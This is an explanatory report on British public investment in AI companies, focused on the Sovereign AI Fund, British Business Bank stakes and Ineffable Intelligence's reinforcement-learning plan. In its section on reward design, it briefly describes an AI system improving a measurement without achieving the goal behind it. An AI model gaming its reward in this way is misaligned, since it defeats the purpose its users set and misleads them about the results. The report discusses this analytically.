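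Contracts bring the government closest to being the anchor customer that ai@cam recommended. The first round was worth £80 million, according to Boardwave, and the scheme later grew to as much as £100 million. Its first four challenges covered productivity in the National Health Service, AI for the armed forces, more efficient use of public supercomputers, and safe use of AI agents. Suppliers keep the intellectual property, so they can sell the same product elsewhere. The sum is still small compared with ordinary public purchasing. In the UK government's *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, Narayan noted that the state spends billions every year on products and services. Once the scheme ends, a start-up that won one of these contracts will still have to persuade a hospital or ministry to pay for its product from the buyer's main budget.

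### Callosum and the first six compute recipients

The fund's first equity investment was in Callosum, which Danyal Akarca and Jascha Achterberg founded after taking doctorates at Cambridge. Most AI systems run on large numbers of identical GPUs. Callosum's software divides a task into parts and sends each part to the model and chip that suit it best, which could make AI cheaper and reduce dependence on a single chipmaker. The software also fits the government's wider plans, because British start-ups that design new chips will need software that lets customers use those chips alongside the ones they already own.

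In August 2026 Callosum announced a $100 million seed round led by the London venture firm Atomico. *HedgeCo.Net* reported in *Callosum Raises a $100 Million Seed Led by Atomico* (2026) that neither the company's valuation nor the size of the state's investment was public, although Bloomberg had called the investment "significant". Callosum attracted a large amount of private money within months of the fund's announcement. Ministers had hoped for this, but one would also expect it if the fund had chosen a company that private investors already wanted.

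Six other companies received computing time instead of an investment. The fund chose them through an open competition, based on their importance to the country, technical quality, growth prospects and need for computing power.

| Company | Work for which it received computing time |
|---|---|
| Prima Mente | models of biological data, for research on Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and other brain diseases |
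| Cosine | programming agents for defence and regulated industries, which can run without an outside connection |
| Cursive | AI agents that continue to learn while people use them |
| Doubleword | cheaper and more secure ways to run trained models |
| Twig Bio | a model for designing microbes that make industrial ingredients |
| Odyssey | models that learn how the world works from images, sound and text |

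Odyssey has a research team in Britain and also operates in California. Under Sovereign AI's rules, applicants for computing time must show substantial AI research in the UK but do not need to base their whole business there. The fund can therefore support an international company's British laboratory, but the company may later use what it learns on Isambard-AI in its American business.

The fund obtained a right of first refusal from some of these companies. Kendall said there were five such agreements. The right lets the fund invest when a company next sells shares, before the company offers that part of the round to anyone else. Successful young companies often have more willing investors than they need, and the right guarantees the fund a place among them.

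These agreements only partly ensure that "the public captures value from the deployment of national resources", as the launch press release said they would. Suppose a company worth £20 million receives computing time worth £2 million and uses it to train a model that raises its value to £40 million. The fund can now buy shares, but at the new price, so the existing shareholders keep the whole £20 million gain and the fund profits only if the value rises again. If the fund had taken £2 million of shares as payment for the computing time, it would have shared in that first gain too. But taking shares would have diluted the founders, and might have put off companies that applied because the help was free.

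A right of first refusal also has no value unless the fund can afford to use it. The most successful recipients are likely to raise the largest rounds at the highest prices, when a cheque of £10 million will buy only a very small stake. For taxpayers, the main benefit of the compute programme may be that the fund can learn about a company by watching it work for several months before deciding whether to invest, far longer than the three days in Wise's example.

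### The British Business Bank and its direct investments

Most of the businesses that the British Business Bank helps have nothing to do with AI. The bank works mainly through other institutions, guaranteeing part of the loans that commercial banks make and investing in private funds whose managers choose the companies. Buying shares directly in a single company is a smaller and newer part of its work.

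The bank created British Patient Capital in 2018 with £2.5 billion to invest over ten years. "Patient" means the investor is prepared to wait a long time for a return, as it must with a company that needs years of research before it can sell anything. British Patient Capital invests mostly in venture funds, but it can also invest directly alongside them. In 2021 the government also gave it a £375 million programme, Future Fund: Breakthrough, to buy shares in companies that do a lot of research.

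In these direct deals the bank co-invests, usually at a price that a private lead investor has already negotiated, and its staff decide whether the company is a good investment on those terms. When the bank invested in Ineffable, Charlotte Lawrence, who runs its direct equity team, praised David Silver's record and the possible importance of his technology, much the same reasons a private investor would have given. Following a private lead protects the bank from paying a price that nobody else would, but it also means the bank tends to invest in companies that have already found money elsewhere.

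Wayve, for example, raised $1.2 billion in February 2026 from investors that included Microsoft, Nvidia and three carmakers, at a post-money valuation of $8.6 billion. Wayve (2026) named the British Business Bank as a new investor without disclosing how much it invested. At that valuation, every $10 million bought about 0.12% of the company. With so many large investors in the round, it seems unlikely that Wayve needed the bank's money to grow. The better argument for the investment is that it gave the British public a share in any future profits, which would otherwise have gone almost entirely to other investors.

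The bank had also bought shares in PolyAI, a London company whose software answers customers' phone calls, when PolyAI raised $86 million in December 2025. PolyAI and Wayve both had products and commercial partners when the bank invested. Ineffable had neither, so it was a riskier investment, even though its founder was better known than most.

The state expects the bank to make money across its portfolio, with a long-standing objective of earning a return at least equal to the government's medium-term borrowing cost. Private venture funds have a much higher target because their investors want compensation for the risk of loss. The bank can therefore accept investments that take longer or pay less, as long as the whole portfolio meets its target.

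Its results so far are hard to judge. The bank reported a large profit for the year to March 2022, when technology shares were expensive, and a loss the following year, after prices had fallen. Most of these gains and losses were changes in the estimated value of shares it still owned. Venture funds commonly take ten years or more to sell their holdings, so the final return on investments that British Patient Capital made after 2018 will not be known until the 2030s.

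More figures are available for an older scheme, the Future Fund, which lent money to start-ups during the Covid-19 pandemic. The loans could turn into shares when a company next raised money. The British Business Bank's *Future Fund Portfolio Overview* reports 1,197 investments, 645 of which had become shareholdings that the bank still held at the time. Conversion shows that a company found new investors or that another event triggered the change, but not that the bank made a profit. The scheme was also open to any company that met its rules and found private investors to match the loan, so it is a poor guide to how well a team performs when it chooses a few companies, such as Wayve and Ineffable.

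### Why the state invests on market terms

Public investors have a legal reason to match the terms of private ones. The Subsidy Control Act 2022 restricts how British public bodies may help businesses, so that public money does not give one company an unfair advantage over its competitors. Help counts as a subsidy only if it gives a business an economic advantage, which means terms the business could not reasonably have expected on the market. Under this rule, known as the commercial market operator principle, a share purchase is not a subsidy if the state pays what a private investor would pay for shares with the same rights.

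The easiest way to show this is to invest at the same time as private investors who are risking substantial sums of their own. The Sovereign AI Fund and the British Business Bank both regularly do so. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister in DSIT, told the House of Lords on 28 April 2026 that the fund "operates on a commercial basis" (Lloyd (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund*). She was answering a question about whether it could support AI companies without checking that they obeyed copyright law. According to its guidance, Sovereign AI carries out due diligence and expects companies to obey the law, including on copyright, which they must do anyway.

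A promise to stay in Britain would be different, because it would restrict what the company could do. Suppose the state fund, when it bought its 100,000 shares in the invented company Tern at £10 each, had also asked Tern to keep its laboratory in Britain for ten years. The founders might have refused, since other investors were offering £10 a share without that condition. If the fund had then offered £13 a share to persuade them, it would have paid £300,000 more than the market price. A private investor would have had no reason to pay the extra, so it would probably have been a subsidy.

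The law therefore allows the state to ask for a promise to stay. If Tern's founders had accepted the condition at £10 a share, there would have been no subsidy, because they would have received no better terms than the market offered. But the state has to obtain the promise without paying for it. Founders who already intend to remain in Britain may agree, because they give up little at the time, but those who think they may want to leave have the most reason to refuse, and their promise would matter most.

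The state may also give a subsidy openly. The Act allows this if the subsidy serves a public purpose, changes what the company does and is no larger than necessary, among other tests. It bans some conditions, including a requirement to use British goods or services instead of imported ones. Free computing time is clearly better than anything a company could get on the market, so the government will usually have to justify it under these tests. As with a grant, it can attach conditions about where the research takes place. This gives the government more control over a company that uses Isambard-AI for free than over one in which it owns a few shares, but only while the company wants the computing time.

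## Ineffable Intelligence and AI that learns from experience

Ineffable had no product and no published research when the two public investors bought their shares. They were investing in David Silver's research plan and his track record. Programs that learn from their own experience, as Silver's superlearner is meant to, have beaten the best human players at several games, but nobody has yet shown that the method works as well on tasks without a clear score.

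### Silver's departure from Google DeepMind

George "Geordie" Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and investor, set up the company in November 2025. Silver had been on sabbatical from Google DeepMind and did not return. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reports that DeepMind told staff in January 2026 that he was leaving, and that he became a director of Ineffable on 16 January. Company records show that Rose gave up significant control a month later and left the board in July. A spokesperson told Kahn in September that Rose was a friend who had helped Silver get the company running, and that Silver did not regard him as a cofounder.

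After AlphaGo, Silver worked on a series of programs that relied less and less on human help. MuZero mastered several games without being given their rules, and AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. He also co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced Gemini, Google's family of language models, so he has first-hand experience of the approach he now rejects.

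Ineffable wants its superlearner to discover "all knowledge from its own experience", starting with basic physical skills, and eventually to surpass human language, science and mathematics. It described this aim in a June 2026 announcement by Google Cloud (2026), its main supplier of computing power. The company compares the importance of such a breakthrough to Darwin's. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, summarises the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." Huang and Lin are partners at Sequoia and have a financial interest in the plan's success.

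### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by repeating a loop. The system observes its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment changes in response and returns a reward, a number that measures how well things went. The training program then adjusts the policy, the rule that sets how likely the system is to choose each action in each state, so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely.

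Suppose a program for a simple board game reaches a position with two legal moves, and its policy picks each half the time. It plays 1,000 games from that position, winning 300 of the 500 in which it chose the first move and 200 of the 500 in which it chose the second. The training program might then change the policy to pick the first move 60% of the time, without anyone having to explain why that move was better.

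A real game has many moves and only one result, which makes it hard to know which moves deserve the credit. A player can blunder and still win. Many systems therefore also learn to estimate the chance of winning from each position, and correct the estimate slightly after every game:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (result − old estimate)

If the old estimate is 0.50, the step size is 0.1 and the program wins (a result of 1), the new estimate is 0.55. Luck averages out over thousands of games. The program can then judge a move by the position it leads to, without playing the game to the end.

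### AlphaZero and self-play

AlphaGo first learned from games between human players, as MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) explained. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess), and learned by playing against itself.

For each position, a neural network produced a probability for every legal move and an estimate of the final result. Before moving, AlphaZero used the network to explore several hundred possible continuations. This search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. When the game ended, the training program adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network made the next search better, which gave the network better examples to learn from.

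Self-play gives a program useful rewards from the start, because even a game of Go between two very weak players has a winner. It also keeps the games from becoming too easy to learn from, because the opponent is always about as strong as the program.

Silver and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. Stockfish examined about a thousand times as many positions per second, so AlphaZero's advantage came from better selecting which positions to examine.

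Learning without human games explains less of this success than Ineffable's investors suggest. Huang and Lin write that removing human examples raised the program's Go rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. In such rating systems, a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, a 2017 *Nature* paper by Silver and colleagues, includes a version of the program that Huang and Lin leave out.

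| Program | Did it start from human games? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor | no | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some hand-designed features. Better engineering therefore explains most of the rise, about 1,100 points, and doing without human knowledge explains about 330. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, so starting from human games had given the older program no lasting advantage.

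### The argument of "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton (2025) argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* for using this method beyond games. Richard Sutton devised several of the basic algorithms of reinforcement learning and won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in vast amounts of human text, then improve it with feedback, often from people who rate its answers. Silver and Sutton accept that this produces systems with very broad abilities, but they think it limits what the systems can achieve. They write that the best sources of human data "have either already been, or soon will be consumed". Even an unlimited supply of human text would not include a proof that nobody has found.

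Human ratings also limit what an AI system can learn, because raters can reward only what they recognise as good. In the second game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but it proved important to the program's victory. Kahn points out that human evaluators might have given such a move a thumbs-down.

Silver and Sutton conclude that AI systems need data that improves as they do, and that only the systems' own experience can supply it. They argue that rewards should come from the consequences of an action instead of an expert's opinion beforehand. For example, an expert who predicts from a recipe that a cake will be good is prejudging it, while a person who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty supplies what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward. People can therefore still take part in the training, as long as they react to results. Such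 systems would also learn continuously over months or years, and might develop ways of reasoning unlike human thought.

The essay does not measure how much useful text is left, or the slowdown that Silver and Sutton call demonstrable. But they limit that claim to progress from human data alone, and by 2025 the leading companies were already adding reinforcement learning to their language models. Silver and Sutton cite two such cases to support their argument. AlphaProof first studied about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to make a language model better at solving problems.

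Both systems combined human data with experience. They are good evidence for adding experience, but they do not show that developers should leave out human data. Silver and Sutton suggest that a small amount of human data may support a great deal of independent learning. Ineffable's plan draws on their essay but goes further by using no human data.

### Learning where there is no clear score

Games became a testing ground for AI partly because they let researchers measure performance, as *Playing With, and Against, Computers* in Communications of the ACM observed. A computer can also simulate a game such as chess perfectly by applying its rules. Most practical problems lack one or both of these advantages.

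| Task | What supplies the reward | Time for one attempt | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess or Go | the rules | seconds | the skill may be of no use elsewhere |
| Formal mathematics | a program that checks proofs | seconds or minutes | nearly all early attempts fail |
| Designing a material | a simulator, then laboratory tests | minutes, then days or weeks | the simulator may be wrong |
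| Developing a drug | the health of patients | months or years | mistakes can injure people |

A system that made one attempt an hour would need about 5,000 years to make as many attempts as AlphaZero made at chess. A thousand laboratories working in parallel at that rate would still need five years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems failed to move from simulation to reality, and that nobody can complete a drug trial overnight.

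Choosing the reward is also difficult. Silver and Sutton propose a second network that combines real measurements to suit the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. But a system can improve a measurement without achieving the goal behind it. Beta blockers, a common heart medicine, lower a person's resting heart rate without making them any fitter. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users report when they are dissatisfied and correcting the reward accordingly. This could work for a fitness plan, where the user soon notices a problem, but it would be much less useful for a drug whose side effects take ten years to appear.

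Ineffable's public answer to these difficulties is simulation. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which is working with the company on its training system, describes models that learn "through simulation and experience" in complex environments, and adds that they may need new designs and new training methods. Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) mentions "engineering environments". Neither company explains what these environments contain, or how a system would apply what it learned there to the real world. Wired called Silver "cagey" about the simulations, according to FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*

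Simulation makes attempts fast and cheap, but it reintroduces human knowledge, because people write simulators from what they already know. A system trained in a simulated world that obeys Newton's laws might become a superb engineer, but it could not discover relativity, because nothing in that world would contradict those laws. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that works out the laws of physics for itself, but inside a simulator it could find only the laws that the programmers had put there. To find others, it would need real experiments, which are slower and more expensive.

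It could still achieve a lot. Engineers have not worked out every consequence of the physics they know, and a better turbine blade would be valuable even if it required no new science. Based on what Ineffable has disclosed, its plan looks more plausible for engineering and mathematics than for medicine or fundamental physics.

### Can only this kind of AI make discoveries?

The government justified its investment partly by contrasting AI that discovers with AI that repeats what people know. In Sovereign AI's announcement (2026), its head of ventures, Joséphine Kant, described a system that "discovers new knowledge from its own experience, rather than ours". Silver similarly told NVIDIA that researchers had largely solved the "easier problem" of building systems that know what humans know, and that the "harder problem" of discovery required a very different approach.

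Lightspeed named its announcement after AlphaGo's Move 37 and presents the move as proof that a machine can produce knowledge its makers lacked. AlphaGo had started by studying human games, so it is a counterexample to the claim that AI can't produce such knowledge if it starts from human data.

Far more important results followed by the end of 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to certain hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that dates from 1859. In the same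 week, Anthropic and OpenAI published rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about the difficulty of computation, as Bauschard (2026) recounted in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*.

The models involved had learned from human text before reinforcement learning improved them. Their success supports Silver's long-held belief in reinforcement learning but contradicts the idea that a system must do without human data to discover anything new.

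Human data may even have made these discoveries easier. A beginner at Go who plays at random will sometimes beat another beginner, but a system that writes random lines of mathematics will almost never prove a theorem, so it gets almost no rewards to learn from. A model trained on textbooks will solve some problems at the first attempt, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. The human proofs that AlphaProof studied probably helped in the same way.

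However, mathematics is unusually similar to a game because a computer can check a formal proof exactly. The 2026 results are therefore weaker evidence about what language models can discover in biology or engineering, where checking an idea may take months. In those fields, both language models and Ineffable's superlearner have few fast, reliable rewards to learn from.

Learning without human data still has some advantages. A system that has never seen how people approach a problem can't inherit their mistaken assumptions, and may try strategies that a language model would be unlikely to produce. It could also learn skills that people find hard to put into words, such as handling objects. If Ineffable keeps to its plan, it will also not need to train on copyrighted books and articles, a practice that has caused other AI companies legal trouble.

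Because its system learns from experience, Ineffable must use computing power to rediscover things that a language model can learn from existing text. It must also find a way for people to tell the system what they want, because a machine that has never encountered English can't follow a request for a better battery. Ineffable expects its superlearner to rediscover language, but a language that machines develop in a simulator may not resemble any human language. Silver and Sutton also accept that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

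The government has therefore used public money to buy a share in an alternative route to discovery while the usual route is working well. There is a reasonable argument for diversifying in this way, since a country would benefit from owning part of a different approach if progress with language models slows. That argument is more modest than the claim that Ineffable can discover things while other systems only copy.

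### What Ineffable had published by December 2026

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, looked for Ineffable's results in the summer of 2026 and found no papers, demonstrations, test scores or timetable. In September, Ineffable confirmed to Kahn that it had made several senior appointments but declined to comment further. It appears to have released no research results by early December. Outsiders must therefore judge the project by Silver's earlier work and by statements from Ineffable, its investors and its suppliers, all of whom benefit if people believe in it.

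Ineffable is building new training environments from scratch, so a year without public results is not evidence of failure. FutureSearch's central estimate for a first public result is February 2028, with an 80% chance that it comes between February 2027 and June 2030. The forecast relies partly on a large group of chips having started work in June 2026. But Google Cloud announced that month only that Ineffable would install such a group, so the chips may have started later.

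FutureSearch thinks the first result is most likely to come from games or simulated environments (33%), compared with 18% for mathematics and a 23% chance of no result before the end of 2028. Another success in games would mostly repeat what Silver achieved at DeepMind. A new material or engineering design that worked in the real world, produced by a system that had seen no human examples, would be much better evidence for the superlearner. If the forecast is roughly right, the public investors may have to decide whether to invest more in Ineffable before anyone outside the company has seen such a material or design.

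## The April 2026 seed round and the size of the public stake

Ineffable announced its seed round on 27 April 2026, when it was five months old. It raised $1.1 billion, which UKTN's *Ineffable Intelligence secures £814m seed round* converted to £814 million. No European company had raised more at the seed stage.

### The investors

Venture firms were interested in David Silver well before he had a company. Heather Gorham, then a partner at the venture firm Flying Fish, approached him in early 2024, nearly two years before he left DeepMind. She wanted to learn about new work in reinforcement learning and to be first in line to invest if he ever started a company. Flying Fish was Ineffable's first investor, Kahn reported, and Gorham has since joined the company, where her work includes fundraising.

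Alfred Lin and Sonya Huang of Sequoia flew to London to secure their firm a place in the round, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*. By February 2026, the press was reporting a valuation of about $4 billion before the new money and saying that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were in talks to invest. The Sovereign AI Fund did not open until April, so the public investors probably accepted a valuation that others had largely settled.

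Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round. The British Business Bank named Nvidia, Google, Index, EQT, Evantic, Flying Fish, DST Global and BOND among the other investors. Most have not said how much they invested, but The Next Web reported that Nvidia's venture arm put in at least $250 million. That is nearly a quarter of the round and more than twelve times what the bank contributed.

Google and Nvidia also supply Ineffable, so some of the money they invested will probably return to them as payment for computing. The public investors have no such sales, so any financial return they get must come from their shares.

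### What the public investors said they were buying

The British Business Bank invested $20 million (£14.8 million) in Ineffable. It called Ineffable an "AI superintelligence company", one that aims to build AI far more capable than any human, and the bank's George Mills called superintelligence one of the most significant opportunities in AI. The UK government's announcement described "a UK-built, self-learning AI" that might lead to advances in science, medicine and engineering, and did not use the word "superintelligence". Ministers may have avoided the term because many people associate it with losing control of the technology.

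In a written answer on 19 March 2026, Kanishka Narayan said the fund would invest in important British companies, "anchoring them here to drive national advantage" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The bank's press release included a disclaimer that the transaction did not "constitute or imply any endorsement, warranty or recommendation" of Ineffable or its products by the bank or the UK government. On the same day, Narayan said Silver had "the full support of the British state". The disclaimer makes it harder for another investor or a customer to claim that they relied on the state's judgement. But people will still treat a public shareholding as a sign of confidence, and ministers plainly wanted them to.

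Sovereign AI has not said how much it invested. The government said that, like most venture capital funds, it does not comment on individual sums because they are "commercially sensitive". It confirmed that the fund's investment was in addition to the bank's $20 million. Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company* reported the sum as undisclosed, and in the summer EMEA Finance reported the same for all three companies in which the fund had bought shares. In a parliamentary answer that gave no amounts, Narayan named the three as Callosum, Ineffable and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind.

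### How much of the company the state owns

The $5.1 billion valuation included the new money, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) by Cooley, the law firm that advised Ineffable on the sale. Most news reports gave the valuation without saying whether it did. The February reports support Cooley's account, because their $4 billion figure plus the $1.1 billion raised equals $5.1 billion.

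The bank's stake is therefore $20 million divided by $5.1 billion, or 0.39%. The bank supplied 1.8% of the money in the round, and the round's investors together bought about 22% of the company. If $5.1 billion had been the pre-money valuation, Ineffable would have been worth $6.2 billion after the round and the bank's stake would have been 0.32%.

Sovereign AI's stake has to be estimated, so the table uses three possible investment sizes. These are £1 million and £10 million, the ends of the fund's usual range, and £20 million, the ceiling 150sec found on the fund's website when the fund launched. The table converts pounds at about $1.35 to the pound, the rate in UKTN's report.

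| If Sovereign AI invested | Its own stake | Both public investors together | Both together, if $5.1 billion were pre-money |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 0.03% | 0.42% | 0.34% |
| £10 million | 0.26% | 0.66% | 0.54% |
| £20 million | 0.53% | 0.92% | 0.76% |

On these assumptions, the two bodies together invested between £16 million and £35 million and own less than 1% of Ineffable. Sovereign AI would have had to invest about £23 million to bring their combined stake to 1%. It could have invested more than assumed, since the round was exceptionally large, but even £50 million would have brought the combined stake to only about 1.7%.

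The true percentages may differ slightly. A post-money valuation normally counts shares that the company has reserved for staff but not yet issued. If a tenth of Ineffable's shares were reserved this way, the bank would own 0.44% of those already issued, and its stake would fall towards 0.39% as staff received the rest. The bank's subsidiary British Patient Capital also manages money for outside investors, and the bank did not say whether any of the $20 million came from them.

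As well as investing in Ineffable, Sovereign AI listed it among the start-ups it was helping with supercomputers and visas, but did not say how much computing time the company would receive. A full allocation, worth perhaps £2 million, could exceed the fund's investment if that investment was at the bottom of the fund's range. Any such help would raise the cost to the public without adding to the state's stake.

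### What the shares could return

Suppose Ineffable raises money twice more. Each time it sells new shares amounting to 20% of the enlarged company, and the bank buys none of them. Each round leaves the bank with four-fifths of its previous percentage:

0.392% × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.251%

If Ineffable is then worth $51 billion, ten times its April valuation, the bank's shares are worth $128 million. That is 6.4 times what the bank paid, rather than ten times, because its stake has been diluted.

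| Value of Ineffable when the bank sells | Value of the bank's shares | Multiple of the $20 million invested |
|---|---|---|
| $5.1 billion | $12.8 million | 0.64 |
| $8 billion | $20 million | 1 |
| $32 billion | $80 million | 4 |
| $51 billion | $128 million | 6.4 |
| $1 trillion | $2.5 billion | 125 |

After two such rounds, Ineffable must be worth about $8 billion for the bank to recover its money. A company can reach a much higher valuation without selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, was valued at $32 billion by April 2025 without a product, as The Next Web noted. But the bank profits only if somebody buys its shares, and investors may offer less by the time it wants to sell. The last row is for the trillion-dollar British company that Peter Kyle hoped for. A company of that size would almost certainly need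 more than two further rounds, so the bank's share would be smaller.

The bank is supposed to earn at least the government's borrowing cost across its whole portfolio. If that cost is 4.5% a year and the bank holds the shares for ten years, $20 million must grow to about $31 million. Suppose the only possible outcomes are a tenfold rise, which would make the shares worth $128 million, and a total loss. The investment would then need at least a 24% chance of success to meet the target on average. Nobody can know the real chance for a company with no published results, and most of the possible outcomes lie between these two.

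The kind of shares the bank bought would matter most if Ineffable did only moderately well. Holders of preference shares are paid before ordinary shareholders when a company is sold. If the bank holds preference shares and another company buys Ineffable for $5.1 billion, the bank could recover its full $20 million instead of the $12.8 million in the table, unless later investors' claims come first. If Ineffable joins a stock exchange instead, its preference shares would normally become ordinary ones and the bank would lose this protection.

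A £10 million investment by Sovereign AI would grow to £64 million in the same $51 billion case. Ineffable would have to be worth about $400 billion for that holding to repay the £500 million fund. The bank's $128 million would be worth £95 million at the April exchange rate, which is less than the British state spends in an hour. A very successful Ineffable could greatly improve the results of the fund or of the bank's direct investments, but it would make almost no difference to the public finances.

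### What is known of the terms

Some of the terms are public by law. A company that issues shares must file a form, Companies House's *SH01* (2026), with the public register, giving the date, details of the shares and a statement of capital. The statement sets out the rights of each class of share, including voting rights. CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, which copies data from the register, lists three such filings, dated 12 March, 7 April and 8 May 2026. The May filing most likely covers the seed round, because it came eleven days after the announcement and is eight pages long, while the others are three pages each.

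These forms do not name the buyers, but the confirmation statement does. A private company must file this statement at least once a year, and it includes any changes in who owns the company's shares. Ineffable's first was due by 2 December 2026. With both documents, a reader can work out what a shareholder paid by multiplying its holding by the price per share. This would fail only if another company held the shares on Sovereign AI's behalf or if the investors had paid different prices. The government may therefore be unable to keep the sum secret for long, even if it declines to comment.

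At about the start of June, the register also listed two directors of Ineffable, evidently Silver and Rose, one living in Britain and one in Canada. The company had appointed both before the seed round. Neither public investor had a director on the board at that point, nor did Sequoia or Lightspeed. An investor can instead negotiate the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings, but the register does not list observers.

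Any other rights, such as regular financial reports or a veto over certain decisions, would be in a private shareholders' agreement. Neither public investor mentioned any when it announced the deal. Sovereign AI promises founders "Market terms", which suggests that it accepted the same terms as other small investors. In large rounds, often only investors above a certain size get the right to detailed information, and $20 million may have been too little to qualify.

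The two public bodies probably signed the same documents, since one team at the law firm Ashurst advised them both. A separate Ashurst team advised Google on its investment in the round. Law firms can act for several buyers of the same shares because the buyers want mostly the same things from the company. Google's interests differ from the state's on one important point, where Ineffable does its work, but this would have been a problem only if the public investors had tried to negotiate over it.

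The government does not seem to have attached such conditions to its investment. When the fund opened, Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing* observed that its terms were not yet clear and that other national funds often ask companies to keep their research in the country. In July 2026 Tom Darling of the campaign group The New Contract published the government's replies to the group's freedom of information requests. In *Who owns the future?*, Darling wrote that the replies showed the government had attached no conditions to the fund's investments, which left it "helpless" to stop companies from moving abroad or selling themselves to a large American company.

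Darling was arguing for a different policy, and he summarised the replies instead of quoting them. A share purchase always involves a contract, so by "no conditions" he presumably meant no conditions on location or ownership. The replies concerned the Sovereign AI Fund, and the British Business Bank may have made separate arrangements for its own $20 million.

A debate in the House of Lords on 1 June supports Darling's account. A peer asked what the fund or the government would do to keep growing companies headquartered in Britain. The minister mentioned public computing power, government purchasing and AI growth zones, where the government makes it easier to build data centres. She did not mention any condition attached to the shares, although that would have been the most direct answer. Ineffable therefore probably gave Sovereign AI no binding promise to stay in Britain.

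### The argument over disclosure

The government has some good reasons not to publish the size of each investment. Founders who knew that Ineffable had received £10 million might ask for the same. If the fund usually invested £10 million but put only £1 million into one company, other investors might conclude that the fund had doubts about that company, which could then find it harder to raise money. Publishing both the amount invested and the percentage stake would also reveal a company's valuation, which some start-ups, such as Callosum, keep private.

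These reasons are weaker in Ineffable's case. The company announced its own valuation, so the fund would not reveal it by publishing the amount it invested. The British Business Bank, which is also publicly owned and competes for places in funding rounds, published the amount it invested on the day of the deal, with no obvious harm to either side. Commercial sensitivity may still explain why the fund wants the same rule for every company, since withholding the figures for only a few would invite speculation, but it doesn't explain why the fund needs a stricter rule than the bank.

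The comparison with private venture funds is also incomplete, because those funds regularly tell their investors what they paid for a stake, even though they seldom tell the public. For Sovereign AI, the equivalent investors are taxpayers. Parliament's auditors can examine the figures in private, which gives some protection against misuse, but other people also need them to judge the fund's choices. A £20 million investment in Ineffable would commit at least 9% of the money available for buying shares to a company with no product, while £1 million would be little more than a gesture of support.

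The public learns less about an investment like this than it would about a grant of the same size. Public bodies must normally enter subsidies of more than £100,000 in a public database, with the recipient's name and the amount, but a share purchase on market terms is not a subsidy. Departments also publish lists of their larger payments, but Sovereign AI buys shares through British Technology Investments, and a payment from the department to that company would not show which business it then invested in. The structure had other purposes, and nothing suggests that ministers chose it to avoid scrutiny.

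Anyone can ask for the sum under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act lets a public body withhold information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. That balance changes with time, because the sum might have affected negotiations in April 2026 but will matter much less once Ineffable has raised money again at a new price. The fund could publish each figure after a year, or after the company's next round, and still avoid most of the commercial harm that earlier disclosure might cause.

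The case for publishing any conditions on the investment is even stronger. Disclosing whether a company has promised to keep its headquarters in Britain wouldn't reveal its valuation or how much the fund usually invests. Other founders might use the information in their own negotiations, but ministers have said the fund exists partly to keep companies in the country, and voters can't judge that claim without knowing whether the companies promised anything in return.

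## Ministers' case for AI sovereignty and the objections to it

The day after the government announced its investment in Ineffable, Liz Kendall told the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank in London, why the state was buying shares in AI companies. She called AI "the engine of economic power and hard power" and said control of it was becoming more concentrated. Five companies, which she did not name, controlled 70% of the world's AI compute, she said, up from about 60% a year earlier.

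She said some countries take AI sovereignty to mean making everything themselves, from energy and chips to finished applications, while others take it to mean having rules that suit their national culture. For Britain, she said, it meant "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience in key national strategic priorities". She rejected isolation and said Britain would keep buying the best foreign technology and welcoming foreign investment. It would gain influence by becoming a "keystone", a supplier that other countries need. *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, the UK government's press release for the speech, describes doing a few things "so crucial that we can never be cut out".

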